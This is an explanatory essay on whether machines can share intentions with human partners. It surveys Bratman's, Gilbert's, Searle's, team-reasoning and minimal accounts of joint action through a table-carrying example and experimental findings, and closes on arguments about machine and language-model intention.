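# Can machines form genuine shared intentions with human partners?

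## What a shared intention is and why machines raise the question

A shared intention is whatever makes the actions of two or more agents something they intend to do together, rather than similar things each does alone at the same time. Philosophers have debated its nature since the late 1980s, and psychologists and roboticists study how partners manage to act together. Standard examples include singing a duet, going for a walk together and carrying a table.

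Two people are carrying a table, too heavy for one, through a doorway and round a corner into the next room. When one slows down, the other feels it through the wood and slows down too. If either let go halfway, the other would have a legitimate complaint, even apart from any injury, because they were carrying it together. Suppose a robot replaces one of them and moves exactly as well, so that a film of the table alone would look the same. Is anything missing? One might answer that nothing is, since the table arrives. One might also say that only the human intends to carry the table, or that the human has nobody to complain to if it drops. These answers concern different things, and it helps to separate them before asking which is right.

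### Intention, desire and prediction

The most widely used account of intention in this field comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that a person who knows there is time for only one can rationally want both to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Intentions, unlike desires, have to fit into a single plan that the agent could carry out if its beliefs are true. Bratman's reason is that people use plans to coordinate their own activities over time and to coordinate with each other, and an inconsistent plan serves neither purpose.

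Bratman's later lecture *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) gives the example of someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan leads them to look for an airline ticket and rules out a ticket to Paris. It leaves open how to get from the airport to the house, and they keep it unless something new turns up. An intention is therefore a state that settles what an agent will do, guides its further planning and resists reconsideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) lists among the benefits of such states being able to decide before moments when one can't think clearly, and easier coordination with other people.

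A goal is a less demanding notion than an intention. In *Coordinating Joint Action*, Butterfill (2017) defines a goal as an outcome to which an action or a piece of behaviour is directed, so it is a state of affairs and not a state of mind. Raising a brood can be a goal of insects' collective behaviour, and getting the table into the next room can be the goal of a robot's movements, whether or not the insects or the robot intend anything.

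Predictions are hard to tell apart from intentions because people express both in the same words. "I am going to carry the table" may be a decision or a forecast. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished the two by the kind of justification a speaker could give, and used the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match it, the mistake may lie in what he did. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related test, in which a statement about one's own future action expresses an intention if the question "Why?", taken as a request for a reason to act, applies to it. The difference matters for machines because robots rely heavily on prediction to work smoothly with people. A robot that forecasts where a person will step next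 has something like the detective's list.

Some philosophers deny that intention is a distinct kind of mental state. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view that an intention is a desire paired with a belief. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, identify an intention with a belief about what one will do. Either view would change what a machine needs in order to intend something, but neither counts a mere prediction as an intention. For Marušić and Schwenkler, the belief must rest on practical reasoning, which evidence about what usually happens does not supply. Bratman's account is more convenient for thinking about machines because it describes intentions largely by their function, so one can ask whether a machine has a state with the same function.

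### Acting together and acting side by side

Psychologists define joint action broadly. The usual working definition, from *Joint action* (Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich, 2006), covers any social interaction in which individuals coordinate in space and time to change something in their surroundings. Butterfill prefers an even broader definition, under which the movements of a shoal are joint actions if fish are agents. By standards like these, the person and the robot may well be performing a joint action already.

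Philosophers usually mean something narrower. In an example from John Searle, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as members of a dance company performing a piece in the park. They are acting together only in the performance, and Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the participants intend. For the same reason, a film of the moving table cannot settle the question about the robot.

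*Walking Together* (Gilbert, 1990) describes Sue Jones out walking alone when a man in a black cloak starts walking beside her, about a foot away. His closeness may disturb her precisely because they are not walking together. Suppose Sue recognises him as Jack Smith and would like his company, and Jack would like hers. Each now has the goal of continuing side by side, but may not know that the other has it too. Suppose, then, that their goals are also common knowledge, which means that each knows of both goals, knows that the other knows, and so on. Gilbert roughly describes such goals as out in the open between them.

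Gilbert argues that even this falls short. If Jack draws ahead, Sue may think him foolish, given what he wants, but she has no standing to rebuke him. She gains that standing if Jack asks whether she would mind his joining her and she says that it would be nice. If he then gets ahead of her, she can call out "Jack!" with some impatience, and both would understand that she may. Two strangers who keep pace on a crowded pavement without colliding can be highly responsive to each other, as Bratman notes, and still lack that standing.

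### Coordination, intention and commitment

Cases like these suggest sorting what a partner contributes under three requirements. Coordination means adjusting to the other partner. Intention means having states that function as intentions to act together. Commitment means owing it to the other partner to do one's part.

People can coordinate without meeting either of the other requirements. In one study that Sebanz and colleagues describe, pairs of people sat side by side in rocking chairs and were told to rock independently at whatever pace they liked. When they watched each other, they drifted into the same rhythm, even if their chairs naturally rocked at different speeds. They hadn't intended to rock together and had no obligation to each other to do so. According to Butterfill, this sort of synchrony can arise without people noticing it, and sometimes while they are trying to avoid it.

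A robot arm could help a person carry a table into the next room without sharing the intention to move it there. The arm could measure the force at its end and move to keep the table level and the force low. It would follow the person through the doorway very well, but it would follow equally well into the street, because its controller has no goal of getting the table into the next room. For the same reason, it would not move a chair out of the way or refuse an errand that would take it elsewhere halfway through. If it let go, the person might get angry, but it is doubtful that the robot would have wronged anyone.

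Philosophers disagree about whether shared intention can exist without commitment. Bratman thinks it can, and gives the example of a string quartet. The cellist fits their part to the viola's because each player intends that they play the piece together, with plans that mesh. This explanation holds even if the players insist that they have no obligations to one another. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) holds that people who act together are obligated to each other to do their parts, and describes a case in which the obligation outlasts the intention. Marta and José have agreed to walk to the bank, but each privately plans to get out of it. If José simply stops, Marta can still demand that he carry on and rebuke him, which a bystander is not obviously in a position to do.

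### What "genuine" could mean

"Genuine" has a fairly plain meaning when applied to coordination. A robot's coordination with a person is genuine only if its movements depend on what the person does. An experimenter can test this by disturbing the person's movements and observing whether the robot's change in response. A robot that replays a recorded path would not respond, though it can seem cooperative because the person does all the adjusting.

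The claim that a machine genuinely intends something has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker one, a machine genuinely intends to carry the table with someone if some state inside it performs the functions on Bratman's list and takes the partner's plans into account. Whether it has such a state depends on how the machine works, so its designers could in principle find out. The stronger reading has a further requirement, such as that the machine understands what it is doing, or that the purpose belongs to the machine and not just to the people who built it. Much of the argument over whether machines can share intentions is about whether this further requirement is justified.

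Commitment is harder to judge, because a machine could show every outward sign of it. It could announce that it will stay to the end, ask before letting go, and apologise afterwards. These signs would not settle whether it owes the person anything. Owing someone an action gives that person the standing to demand it, and a demand about a dropped table should arguably go to the owner or the manufacturer.

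A person holding the other end has reason to care about all of this, but at different times. Coordination is enough for the next half second. If the door is locked, it matters whether the partner will look for another way in. Bratman's account gives a reason to expect that of a partner with the right intention, because someone who intends that two people travel together is under rational pressure to help with the other's luggage if needed. And a person who takes the lower end on a staircase is relying on the partner not to abandon the job when something better comes along. Someone who takes a machine's smooth movement as a sign that it will also help and see the job through may trust it on a staircase when the evidence only justifies trusting it on a flat floor.

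### The table in the laboratory

Experimenters who study tasks like this call a pair of partners a dyad. In co-manipulation, two partners move one object at the same time, or hold two mechanically linked handles, so that each feels what the other does. The haptic channel is the information that reaches a partner through touch, force and the felt position of the limbs. People carrying a table get much of what they need to know this way, often faster than they could say it. *A joint action perspective on embodiment* (van der Wel, Sebanz and Knoblich, 2016) gives the example of two people lifting a tray full of glasses from opposite ends, who have to start at precisely the same time.

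### What the table has to do with alignment

In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. This is hard partly because people seldom state what they want in full, and sometimes work it out only as they go. A joint task is a small case of this problem, since the machine has to find out what its partner wants while already acting.

Sebanz and colleagues give the example of someone dragging a large table with their hands behind their back. An observer can work out that the person is using such an awkward grip only to avoid obstacles on the way. Having understood the goal, the observer can help by taking hold of the table with their hands in front, instead of unhelpfully copying the awkward grip. Working out what an agent is trying to do from what it does is called goal inference. Researchers have built formal models around it, including the assistance game,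 in which a person and a machine share one reward but only the person knows what it is.

Success at goal inference would not show that a machine shares an intention with anyone. A machine could infer the person's goal correctly without having any obligation to them, and a fully committed partner could still misunderstand the goal and carry the table to the wrong room. Mistakes are also easy to catch when carrying a table, because the person knows where it is going and can feel a wrong move within seconds. Neither is true of much of what people now ask AI systems to do, so success with tables would be weak evidence about alignment in general.

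### Kinds of evidence

Philosophical argument can establish what a shared intention requires and show that a proposed condition is too weak, as Gilbert does with the example of Sue and Jack, but it cannot establish whether a particular robot meets those requirements.

Studies of children and apes help show what mental abilities joint action requires. Sebanz and colleagues observe that children start building castles and playing ball with others at about 12 to 18 months. At the same age they develop joint attention, in which two individuals attend to the same thing and both are aware that they are doing so together. Children's understanding of other minds is far from complete at that age, which counts against any theory that joint action requires a great deal of such understanding. But researchers have to infer a child's intentions from behaviour, and an inference that is reasonable for a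 child may fail for a machine built to produce the same behaviour.

Experiments on physically coupled pairs, in which each partner feels the force the other applies, measure coordination closely but reveal little about commitment. When a robot replaces one partner, the experimenter knows its program and can change it to find out what the human responds to. Such experiments can also record the sense of joint agency, the feeling of controlling an outcome together with a partner. This feeling is a fact about the person, who might have it even with a machine that has no intentions.

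Formal models specify which states a machine would need and what behaviour follows from them, provided that real people behave roughly as the models assume. Tests of current AI systems are the most direct evidence about existing machines. But most of these tests measure whether the task was completed, and a system that merely predicts its partner well can get the same score as one that intends to do the task jointly.

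## Philosophical theories of shared intention

Two people who carry a table together each have their own intentions, and philosophers disagree about what more it takes for them to intend to carry it together. *Joint Guidance*, a recent preprint, sorts the main answers by where they locate the sharing. Bratman locates it in what each person intends, John Searle in a special way of intending, and Gilbert in the subject, which she takes to be the two people jointly. Another theory, from game theory, focuses instead on how each person reasoned before forming the intention.

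The theories also have different aims, which affects what counts against them. Bratman looks for sufficient conditions for acting together and leaves open that people may do so in other ways. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert asks what people have in mind when they say that they did something together, and offers conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A case of acting together that doesn't meet a theory's conditions therefore counts against Gilbert's theory but not Bratman's.

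### Bratman's interlocking plans

The simplest proposal is that two people share an intention to go to New York if each intends that the two of them go, and both know this. Bratman rejects it with an example in which two members of the Mafia each intend that they go to New York together, but each plans to force the other into the boot of a car and drive there. Even if both know this, they don't share an intention to go, because neither wants the other's intention to play any part in getting them there.

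Bratman's remedy is to make the partner's intention part of what each person intends. Two people share an intention to paint a house, for example, if:

1. each intends that they paint the house;
2. each intends that they do so by way of the other's intention as well as their own, and by way of subplans that mesh;
3. all of this is common knowledge between them.

In later versions of his theory, Bratman adds that each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's, and that the two respond to each other while they act. Bratman's conditions are precise enough that computer scientists have written related ones in formal logic for teams of machines.

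Subplans are each person's plans for how to do the joint activity, and they mesh if it is possible to carry all of them out. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person plans to paint the house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple all over, so it seems wrong to say that they share an intention to paint it. Partners don't have to agree about everything, though. Members of rival parties can pass a law together even if each finds the other's reasons for it unacceptable. But it is not enough for plans to mesh by luck, since partners who would do nothing if their plans conflicted are not really cooperating.

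One attraction of this theory is that it derives social pressure from ordinary individual rationality. If two people each intend that they get a table through the house together by way of plans that mesh, then for either to ignore the other's choice of door is as irrational as any other inconsistency in one's own plans, even if neither has a special duty to the other.

David Velleman raised a difficulty about the first condition. To intend something is to settle that it will happen, so it seems that people can only intend what is up to them. If I can settle that we will have dinner together, you apparently have no say in it, and the dinner isn't shared. Bratman replies that people can intend things that depend on factors outside their control, as long as they can reasonably predict those factors. For example, someone can intend to spend the afternoon sunbathing if the forecast is good. But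 treating a partner like the weather may not be compatible with treating them as a partner. Bratman's reply is more plausible when the other person is only waiting for a sign of willingness, because declaring one's intention then helps make the prediction true. Velleman instead proposed conditional intentions, in which each person intends to act if the other intends likewise. Critics answer that two such intentions may settle nothing, because they are as consistent with doing nothing as with going ahead.

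Another objection is that the theory is circular. If each person has to intend that they carry the table *together*, the definition seems to use the idea it was supposed to explain. Bratman answers by describing the activity neutrally. His first condition refers to two people moving a table from one room to another in a sense that leaves open whether they share an intention.

Shared intention may not require common knowledge. Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, observes that most reductionists assume this condition without arguing for it. He argues that people can be jointly responsible for what they do, and can treat each other as partners rather than tools, without common knowledge. If he is right, Bratman's account is little affected, because Bratman's conditions are meant only to be sufficient and so may include more than is necessary.

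### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert describes two hikers, Ned and Olive, who plan to climb to the top of a hill. Early on, Ned realises that this will be too much for him and decides to go only half way, but he puts off telling Olive. They meet Pam, who asks how far they intend to go, and Olive answers that they intend to hike to the top. Gilbert thinks Olive's answer is correct. If it is, the shared intention has survived without Ned's own intention, and he could not end it just by changing his mind. Michael and Butterfill (2022), in *Intuitions about Joint Commitment*, compare this with Bratman's verdict that once Ned has changed his mind, the two "no longer have a shared intention to climb to the top".

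Gilbert (2009), in *Shared intention and personal intentions*, proposes three criteria that any theory of shared intention should satisfy. According to the disjunction criterion, people can share an intention even if they lack the matching personal intentions. In her most extreme case, Marta and José are walking to the bank, but each secretly means to cut the walk short, she by starting a quarrel and he by complaining about his knee. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank is still their collective goal, although neither has it as a personal goal.

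The concurrence criterion is that nobody can properly drop out or change the plan without the others' agreement, unless they had an understanding to the contrary. Such understandings are common. In one of Gilbert's examples, Patty runs into Fred on Fifth Avenue and they walk along talking, both understanding that they will do so for as long as it suits them, so Patty can stop whenever she likes. But she may need Fred's agreement to go exactly as far as he is going. When she hears that he is heading for Central Park and says she'll go there too, he replies "O-kay", perhaps a little uneasily.

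The obligation criterion is that each party owes it to the others to do their part. Gilbert's account of shared intention is designed to satisfy all three criteria at once, and in the basic case it comes to this:

1. each person openly expresses readiness to be jointly committed with the other;
2. they do so in conditions of common knowledge;
3. what they are jointly committed to is intending, as a body, to do a certain thing.

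To intend something as a body is, roughly, to speak and act together as a single person with that intention would. People can commit to this through an explicit agreement, but they don't need one. For example, if Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London together, and the two exchange pleased glances and start working out the details, they share an intention to go.

Gilbert explains the obligation by how the commitment was made. Both parties imposed it, so each co-authored a requirement on what both will do. When José stops in the street, Marta can demand that he go on because, in a sense, she is demanding something already hers. This doesn't make the obligation a moral one. Bratman had objected that a pillager and a lazy plunderer can raid a village together although neither could have a duty to do his share of the raiding. Gilbert replies that the plunderer does owe the pillager his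 share, in her sense, but should not do it.

Many philosophers find it too strong to say that participants can't leave without the others' permission, and some would accept a weaker commitment that a participant can end alone. Others suspect that this account is also circular, since two people who express their readiness to each other already seem to be doing something together. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, defends Gilbert against the related charge that joint commitment is a mysterious new ingredient. He compares it to having promised, which consists in an earlier act that nobody has yet fulfilled or released. No one complains that philosophers can't say what having promised is made of. The comparison is helpful, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because making an agreement also seems to be something people do together.

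Smith also argues that both theories require partners to persist through difficulties, be flexible about who does what and help each other while a shared intention lasts. The theories differ mainly in how the intention ends. Under Bratman's theory, either partner can end it at will by ceasing to intend, while under Gilbert's, ending it takes both partners unless they have already done what they set out to do.

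### The 2022 exchange

Bratman and Gilbert returned to their disagreement in 2022. Bratman suggested that the ordinary idea of acting together has two aspects. One concerns what happens when people act together, which a theory should explain by describing the states that produce their coordinated behaviour. The other concerns what people who act together normally owe each other. In his view, Gilbert describes the second richly and then builds it into her account of the first.

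Bratman presses the point with the example of Marta and José, who each intend *not* to complete their walk to the bank. Their intentions would therefore explain why the walk breaks down. If they still have a "collective goal" of getting to the bank, that goal does not directly explain their behavior in the way intentions usually do. Bratman accepts that their agreement may give each of them an obligation, but he thinks this claim needs a principle that someone has to defend. Elsewhere he appeals to the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon's principle that people should live up to expectations about their conduct that they have deliberately created in others. Such obligations can help a shared intention last, because a partner who feels bound is less likely to drop out.

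Gilbert answered with a story about a customer who wants to buy human-like creatures to carry a heavy table up the steps to her house. One firm offers creatures built to Bratman's design. The customer worries that one of them might be drawn to something else and drop its intention, which would make its partner's intention lapse too. The firm could give its creatures a moral sense, but it can't guarantee the results, since a creature might become a follower of Ayn Rand and decide it is free to leave whenever it wants. The customer instead buys from a rival firm, whose creatures understand joint commitments, know that they can't cancel such a commitment alone, and expect a rebuke if they try.

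The story gives good reason to think that joint commitments would be useful, but it is less clear that acting together consists in having them. A creature can know that it owes its partner something and still walk off, so what the customer really wants is creatures disposed to honour such commitments. Bratman can agree that this disposition makes shared intentions more stable. Gilbert can fairly reply that Bratman's theory leaves out something people care about. When someone lets go of a table they had agreed to help carry, their partner can complain that they broke the agreement, which is different from complaining that they were irrational.

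### Do other people share Gilbert's intuitions?

Much of this argument rests on two philosophers' intuitions about a case involving a hiker. Gilbert also claims that parties to a shared intention understand that they have these obligations, so what other people think matters to her theory. Michael and Butterfill, who say they have no stable intuitions of their own, presented her cases to members of the public in three online experiments.

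The first experiment divided 92 participants among three versions of the hike. In one, Ned and Olive have a joint plan to hike to the top of the hill. In another, both have secretly decided to go only half way. In the last, they never had a joint plan, and Olive comes across Ned on the path. Each version ends with Olive telling Pam, "Our intention is to hike to the top of the hill." Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the statement was accurate, that the two had a commitment to walk to the top, and that they had an obligation to do so. The second experiment, with 91 people, replaced Olive's words with the more natural "We will walk to the top of the hill." The third, with 63, was about two people playing a five-set tennis match who have both privately decided to stop after the second set. It left out the version without a joint plan. The average ratings were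 as follows.

| Case and question | Plan intact | Both have secretly given up | No joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hike, "our intention": statement accurate | 4.56 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Hike, "our intention": committed | 4.08 | 2.43 | 2.89 |
| Hike, "we will": statement accurate | 4.50 | 2.44 | 2.71 |
| Hike, "we will": committed | 4.19 | 2.93 | 3.00 |
| Tennis: statement accurate | 3.88 | 3.47 | not tested |
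| Tennis: committed | 3.70 | 2.83 | not tested |

Gilbert's theory predicts that the first two columns will match, with both well above the last. In the hiking cases, the secret quitters scored about the same as people who had never had a joint plan. (The paper reports one of these differences, 2.43 against 2.86, as significant, but an effect that small in groups of about thirty would not normally be, and the paper's discussion treats the two as alike.) The tennis results fit her theory better. The small drop in accuracy ratings was not significant, although the drop in commitment was. Ratings of obligation hardly varied between versions in any of the experiments, perhaps because the word sounds too strong for a hike or a game of tennis.

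These results count against Gilbert, but not decisively. In her original story Olive still means to reach the top, but in the experiment she has given up too, so participants may have rated her statement lower because she was misleading Pam. Michael and Butterfill point out that Gilbert could be wrong about cases where both people have changed their minds and still be right that one person can't end a shared intention alone. She could then keep the original case of Ned, but would have to give up the case of Marta and José. They also discuss earlier experiments by Javier Gomez-Lavin and Matthew Rachar, which suggested that people feel obliged to tell a partner they are leaving, but not to ask permission. Guido Löhr objected that the questions had asked whether people "should" give notice but whether they "have to" get permission, which could explain part of the difference. Michael and Butterfill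 conclude that intuitions, even from a large sample, are a poor basis for a theory of joint action.

### Searle's we-intentions

Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed in 1988 that a member of a group intends to do something with the others if that person:

1. intends to do their own part in it;
2. believes that the conditions for success obtain;
3. believes that the members of the group mutually believe this.

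Searle's counterexample is a graduating class at a business school. The graduates have all learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, and believe that they will help humanity most if each pursues their own selfish interests. Each intends to do their part in helping humanity this way, and believes that the others believe and intend the same. They seem to meet the conditions, but they compete with each other and do nothing together. Searle contrasts them with graduates who hold the same theory and make a solemn pact on graduation day to help humanity in this way. Those graduates do have a collective intention, even if they then behave exactly as the first group does.

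Searle thinks the definition can't be repaired by requiring each graduate to intend to do their part in something the group does *together*, because that requirement assumes the notion that needed explaining. He concludes that no combination of ordinary intentions and beliefs adds up to a collective intention. In his view, people who act together have a different kind of state, a "we-intention", and their intentions to do their own parts derive from it. In his example of two cooks making hollandaise sauce, one stirs and the other pours, each as part of their making the sauce together. If the one who stirs were just taking advantage of somebody else's pouring, the same sauce would result without a we-intention.

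Searle locates we-intentions in individual minds, not in a group mind. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, sets out the two constraints behind this view. The first is that society consists only of individuals, so all intentions must be in individual minds. The second is that what a person intends cannot depend on whether they are right about the world. So someone can have a we-intention alone. I may think that we are pushing a stalled car when you are only stretching your calves against it, or when I am hallucinating and nobody is there.

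Ludwig doubts that we-intentions explain much. If a passer-by joins someone who is already pushing a car, the first person acquires some new beliefs and accepts the help, but it is hard to believe that their intention changes into another kind of state. He also argues that unconnected people can have the right we-intentions. Suppose three people in separate institutions each dream that an angel has ordered them to help blow up the Golden Gate Bridge with partners they will never meet. They escape, plant explosives at different points on the same day and set them off at the same moment, each wrongly believing that the plan is a joint one. Their explosions destroy the bridge, but they don't intentionally destroy it together.

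Searle later conceded part of this point. According to the survey *Beyond the Big Four and the Big Five*, in 2010 he added a requirement that each participant also have beliefs about what the others intend to do. But the three bombers already have such beliefs, and their beliefs are true. Their intentions still lack any connection to one another, which Bratman and Gilbert both require, though in different ways.

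### Team reasoning

Gold and Sugden (2006), in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, argue that accounts built from individual mental states, in their core form, wrongly imply that people collectively intend every Nash equilibrium they reach. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no one could do better by changing only their own choice, and many Nash equilibria are not cooperative.

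The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Team Reasoning*, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the equilibrium. Suppose that each player intends to do their part in mutual defection and expects the other to do the same, and that all this is common knowledge. By a test like Tuomela and Miller's, they collectively intend mutual defection, although they have failed to cooperate. Bratman's account can exclude this case because neither player intends that they *both* defect, and each would prefer the other to cooperate. Gold and Sugden object that theorists can exclude such cases only by stipulation or by adding conditions that create new problems.

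Their alternative starts from a puzzle about a much friendlier game, Hi-Lo. Suppose two people have picked up a table in a room too noisy for them to talk, and each has to start moving towards either a wide door or a narrow one. They do best if both choose the wide door, less well if both choose the narrow one, and get nowhere if they choose different doors. *Team Reasoning* uses these payoffs, with the first player's written first:

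| | Partner heads for wide door | Partner heads for narrow door |
|---|---|---|
| **You head for wide door** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **You head for narrow door** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both people should obviously head for the wide door, but this is surprisingly hard to show if each asks "What should I do?" Let *p* be the probability that your partner heads for the wide door. Heading there yourself is worth 2*p* on average, and heading for the narrow door is worth 1 − *p*, so the wide door is better if *p* is greater than 1/3. But your partner is working out the same thing about you, so *p* depends on what they expect you to do, which depends on what they expect you to expect. The reasoning has no starting point. Two perfectly rational people could both head for the narrow door because each expected the other to, and neither would have made a mistake. In another equilibrium, both choose at random and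 pick the wide door one time in three. Each then gets an average of 2/3, which is less than they would get by always meeting at the narrow door.

A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" and compares the four combinations of choices instead of their own two options. Both taking the wide door is best for the pair, so the team reasoner heads for it without needing to estimate *p*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the team counts the sum of its members' payoffs, mutual cooperation scores 4, one-sided defection 3 and mutual defection 2, so a team reasoner cooperates there too.

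For Gold and Sugden, an intention is collective when it results from team reasoning. Butterfill's lecture slides *From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention* describe team reasoning as leading to a shared intention, just as ordinary reasoning leads to an individual one. An analysis that starts from the finished intention therefore misses what made it collective. On this account, the business-school graduates without a pact had no collective intention because each asked what they themselves should do, even though the answer they had learned referred to humanity.

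However, people can choose the wide door without reasoning as a team. If you assume your partner will pick a door at random, then *p* is 1/2 and the wide door is the better bet. A partner who expects you to think like this will choose it too. Economists have developed this step-by-step guessing into a serious rival explanation of how people coordinate, which doesn't require anyone to think in terms of "we".

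Roth asks why a team reasoner should expect the partner to reason as a team too. If the expectation rests on evidence about what the partner will do, team reasoning starts to look like individual reasoning with a good estimate of *p*. Roth argues that team reasoning remains distinct only if it has a rational expectation that does not come from evidence, which is an unusual requirement. Michael Bacharach, one of the founders of the theory, thought that people come to identify with a group through a psychological process they don't choose. That would explain why they reason as a team, but it would hardly show whether they are right to. In his later work, Tuomela held that full cooperation involves acting for reasons that belong to the group. As Petersson notes, Tuomela assumed, unlike Bacharach, that switching between an individual and a collective perspective can be a matter of rational choice.

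### Pacherie and Butterfill: asking less of the partners

Bratman's conditions require each partner to have intentions about the other's intentions, and Butterfill has objected that young children seem to act together before they could manage this. Elisabeth Pacherie's *Intentional joint agency* (2013) responds by using team reasoning to construct what she calls "shared intention lite". She doesn't claim that Bratman is wrong about adults who make elaborate plans together. Her aim is to describe a simpler form of shared intention from which the sophisticated kind could develop. Two people share an intention of this sort if:

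1. each thinks of themselves as a member of a team made up of the two of them;
2. each believes that the other does too;
3. each reasons that a certain course of action is best for the team;
4. each therefore intends to do their own part in it.

In the table example, each partner has to see the pair as a unit with a job to do and work out which door is best for the pair. Neither has to intend anything about the other's intentions.

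*From Team Reasoning to Shared Intention* tests the account with two people who each see themselves as part of the team but doubt that the other does. They do their parts anyway, partly because the other might join in and partly to look like good team players. If asked, both could reasonably deny that they share an intention. Pacherie can rule out this case with her second condition, which she regards as a default expectation that comes with identifying with a group. But the slides point out that similar doubts could arise about whether the other person has reached the same conclusion about what is best for the team. They also question whether the account is as "lite" as claimed, since that depends on how much it takes to have an intention.

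Butterfill himself goes further and describes a minimal kind of joint action that doesn't need a shared intention. It relies on goals instead. Roughly, two people's actions have a shared goal if:

1. each person's actions are directed to the same outcome;
2. each wants and expects the other to act towards that outcome;
3. each wants and expects the outcome to come about as a common effect of what both of them do.

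A person who meets these conditions has to recognise what the other's actions are aimed at, but needs no view about the other's plans or beliefs. The conditions still exclude the two gangsters, because neither wants their arrival in New York to result from both their efforts.

Gilbert's Sue and Jack can meet Butterfill's minimal conditions even before either has spoken. Each acts to keep them together, expects the same of the other and wants the walk to result from both their actions. Gilbert holds that they are not yet walking together. Butterfill can accept this and reply that "joint action" covers several things, of which his conditions describe only one. That reply is reasonable, but it means that meeting the minimal conditions does not show whether partners owe each other anything.

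### What each theory requires

Having the right intentions beforehand does not guarantee that people are in control while they act. *Joint Guidance* imagines two climbers with linked harnesses who have agreed to lean back over a cliff on the count of three. At "three" both faint from fear, slump backwards into the right position and descend in sync. Their shared intention caused the descent they intended, but they didn't perform it. The preprint argues that all the standard theories also need to explain how partners guide a joint action as it unfolds. Bratman's theory seems less vulnerable to this objection than the others, because it requires partners to respond to each other while they act, and the unconscious climbers were not responding to anything.

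The table below shows how each theory treats the three requirements. "Not included" means the theory does not make the requirement a condition of acting together, though its author may still think partners usually meet it.

| Theory | Coordination | Intention | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Subplans that mesh, and responsiveness while acting | Each intends that they act, by way of both their intentions | Not included; obligations often accompany shared intention and help to stabilise it |
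| Gilbert | Follows from the commitment to act as a single agent would | Joint commitment to intend as a body; matching personal intentions unnecessary | Essential; neither party can cancel it alone |
| Tuomela and Miller (1988) | Each does a part in the group's action | Each intends to do their own part, with beliefs about success | Not included |
| Searle | Each person's part derives from the collective aim, but the theory says little about how the parts fit | A primitive we-intention in each person's mind | Not included |
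| Gold and Sugden | Each picks out their part in the combination that is best for the team | An intention formed by team reasoning | Not included |
| Pacherie | As for team reasoning, with each expecting the other to identify with the team | Each intends their own part because it is best for the team | Not included |
| Butterfill | Each expects the outcome to result from both partners' actions | Actions directed to one goal; no shared intention needed | Not included |

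## Arguments over whether a machine can meet the conditions

Most theories of shared intention require each partner to intend something. If machines could not intend anything, a robot could still coordinate with a person to carry a table, but on those theories the two could not share an intention. Other objections are narrower. For example, some philosophers would accept that a machine can have goals and plans but deny that it could ever owe anyone its share of the work.

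### Do intentions need a living body?

Searle argued in 1984 that mental states are biological phenomena, like growth, digestion and the secretion of bile. On this view, a machine without the right biology has no intentions, so its behavior doesn't count as action. A person who moves a table with a robot is only using a tool.

The philosophers Strasser and Wilby reply in *The AI-Stance* that non-living materials might realise agency too. They offer this as an alternative starting point and don't try to prove it, so whether the biological argument works still depends on what sort of thing an intention is. If intentions are like digestion, Searle has a point, because a computer model of a stomach digests nothing. But a robot that carries a table has really carried it, whatever the robot is made of. Bratman's intentions are more like carrying, since he identifies them by what they do. To exclude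 machines, Searle would have to name something that such a description leaves out, and the obvious candidate is consciousness. The biological argument therefore fails if a state with the right function is enough for genuine intention. If genuine intention requires more, the argument might succeed, but the comparison with bile doesn't show that it does.

Searle holds that someone can have a we-intention even if their partner is a hallucination. On his theory, a person carrying a table with a robot could therefore have a complete we-intention even if the robot had no corresponding intention. The person would be wrong about their partner but not about their own intention.

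### Davidson's web of beliefs

The philosopher Donald Davidson set a different condition, which doesn't depend on biology. As Strasser and Wilby reconstruct his argument, an intentional action needs a belief and a desire that cause the action and make sense of it, and nobody can have just one belief and one desire. Someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must also believe that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. Without those beliefs, the intention would have no clear content. Having intentions therefore requires a large and mostly coherent web of beliefs, and Davidson thought the difference between having such a web and having none was "dramatic".

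Strasser and Wilby object that this divide would exclude infants and non-human animals, although research suggests that they can take part in joint actions. They also find it implausible that a child, or a species, could go from having no intentions to having a full web of them all at once. This is a good reason to think that a partner needs less than an adult human has. But a follower of Davidson could accept that toddlers cooperate without having intentions. And even if toddlers do have intentions, it doesn't follow that any existing machine has what a toddler has.

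Language models have changed this argument more than the replies to it have. A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to give answers that people rate highly. Asked about coffee, it can supply the connections that Davidson wanted, while a robot arm that only keeps a table level cannot. Coherence is harder, because a model may contradict its own answer when the question is worded differently. So whether a machine could satisfy Davidson is now partly an empirical question about how stable its behaviour is.

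### Do language models have intentions?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide this question into whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act.

They think the evidence for representations is strong. In one of their main examples, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers left out of the model's training every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, it played those games just as well as the others, which shows that it had not simply memorised games.

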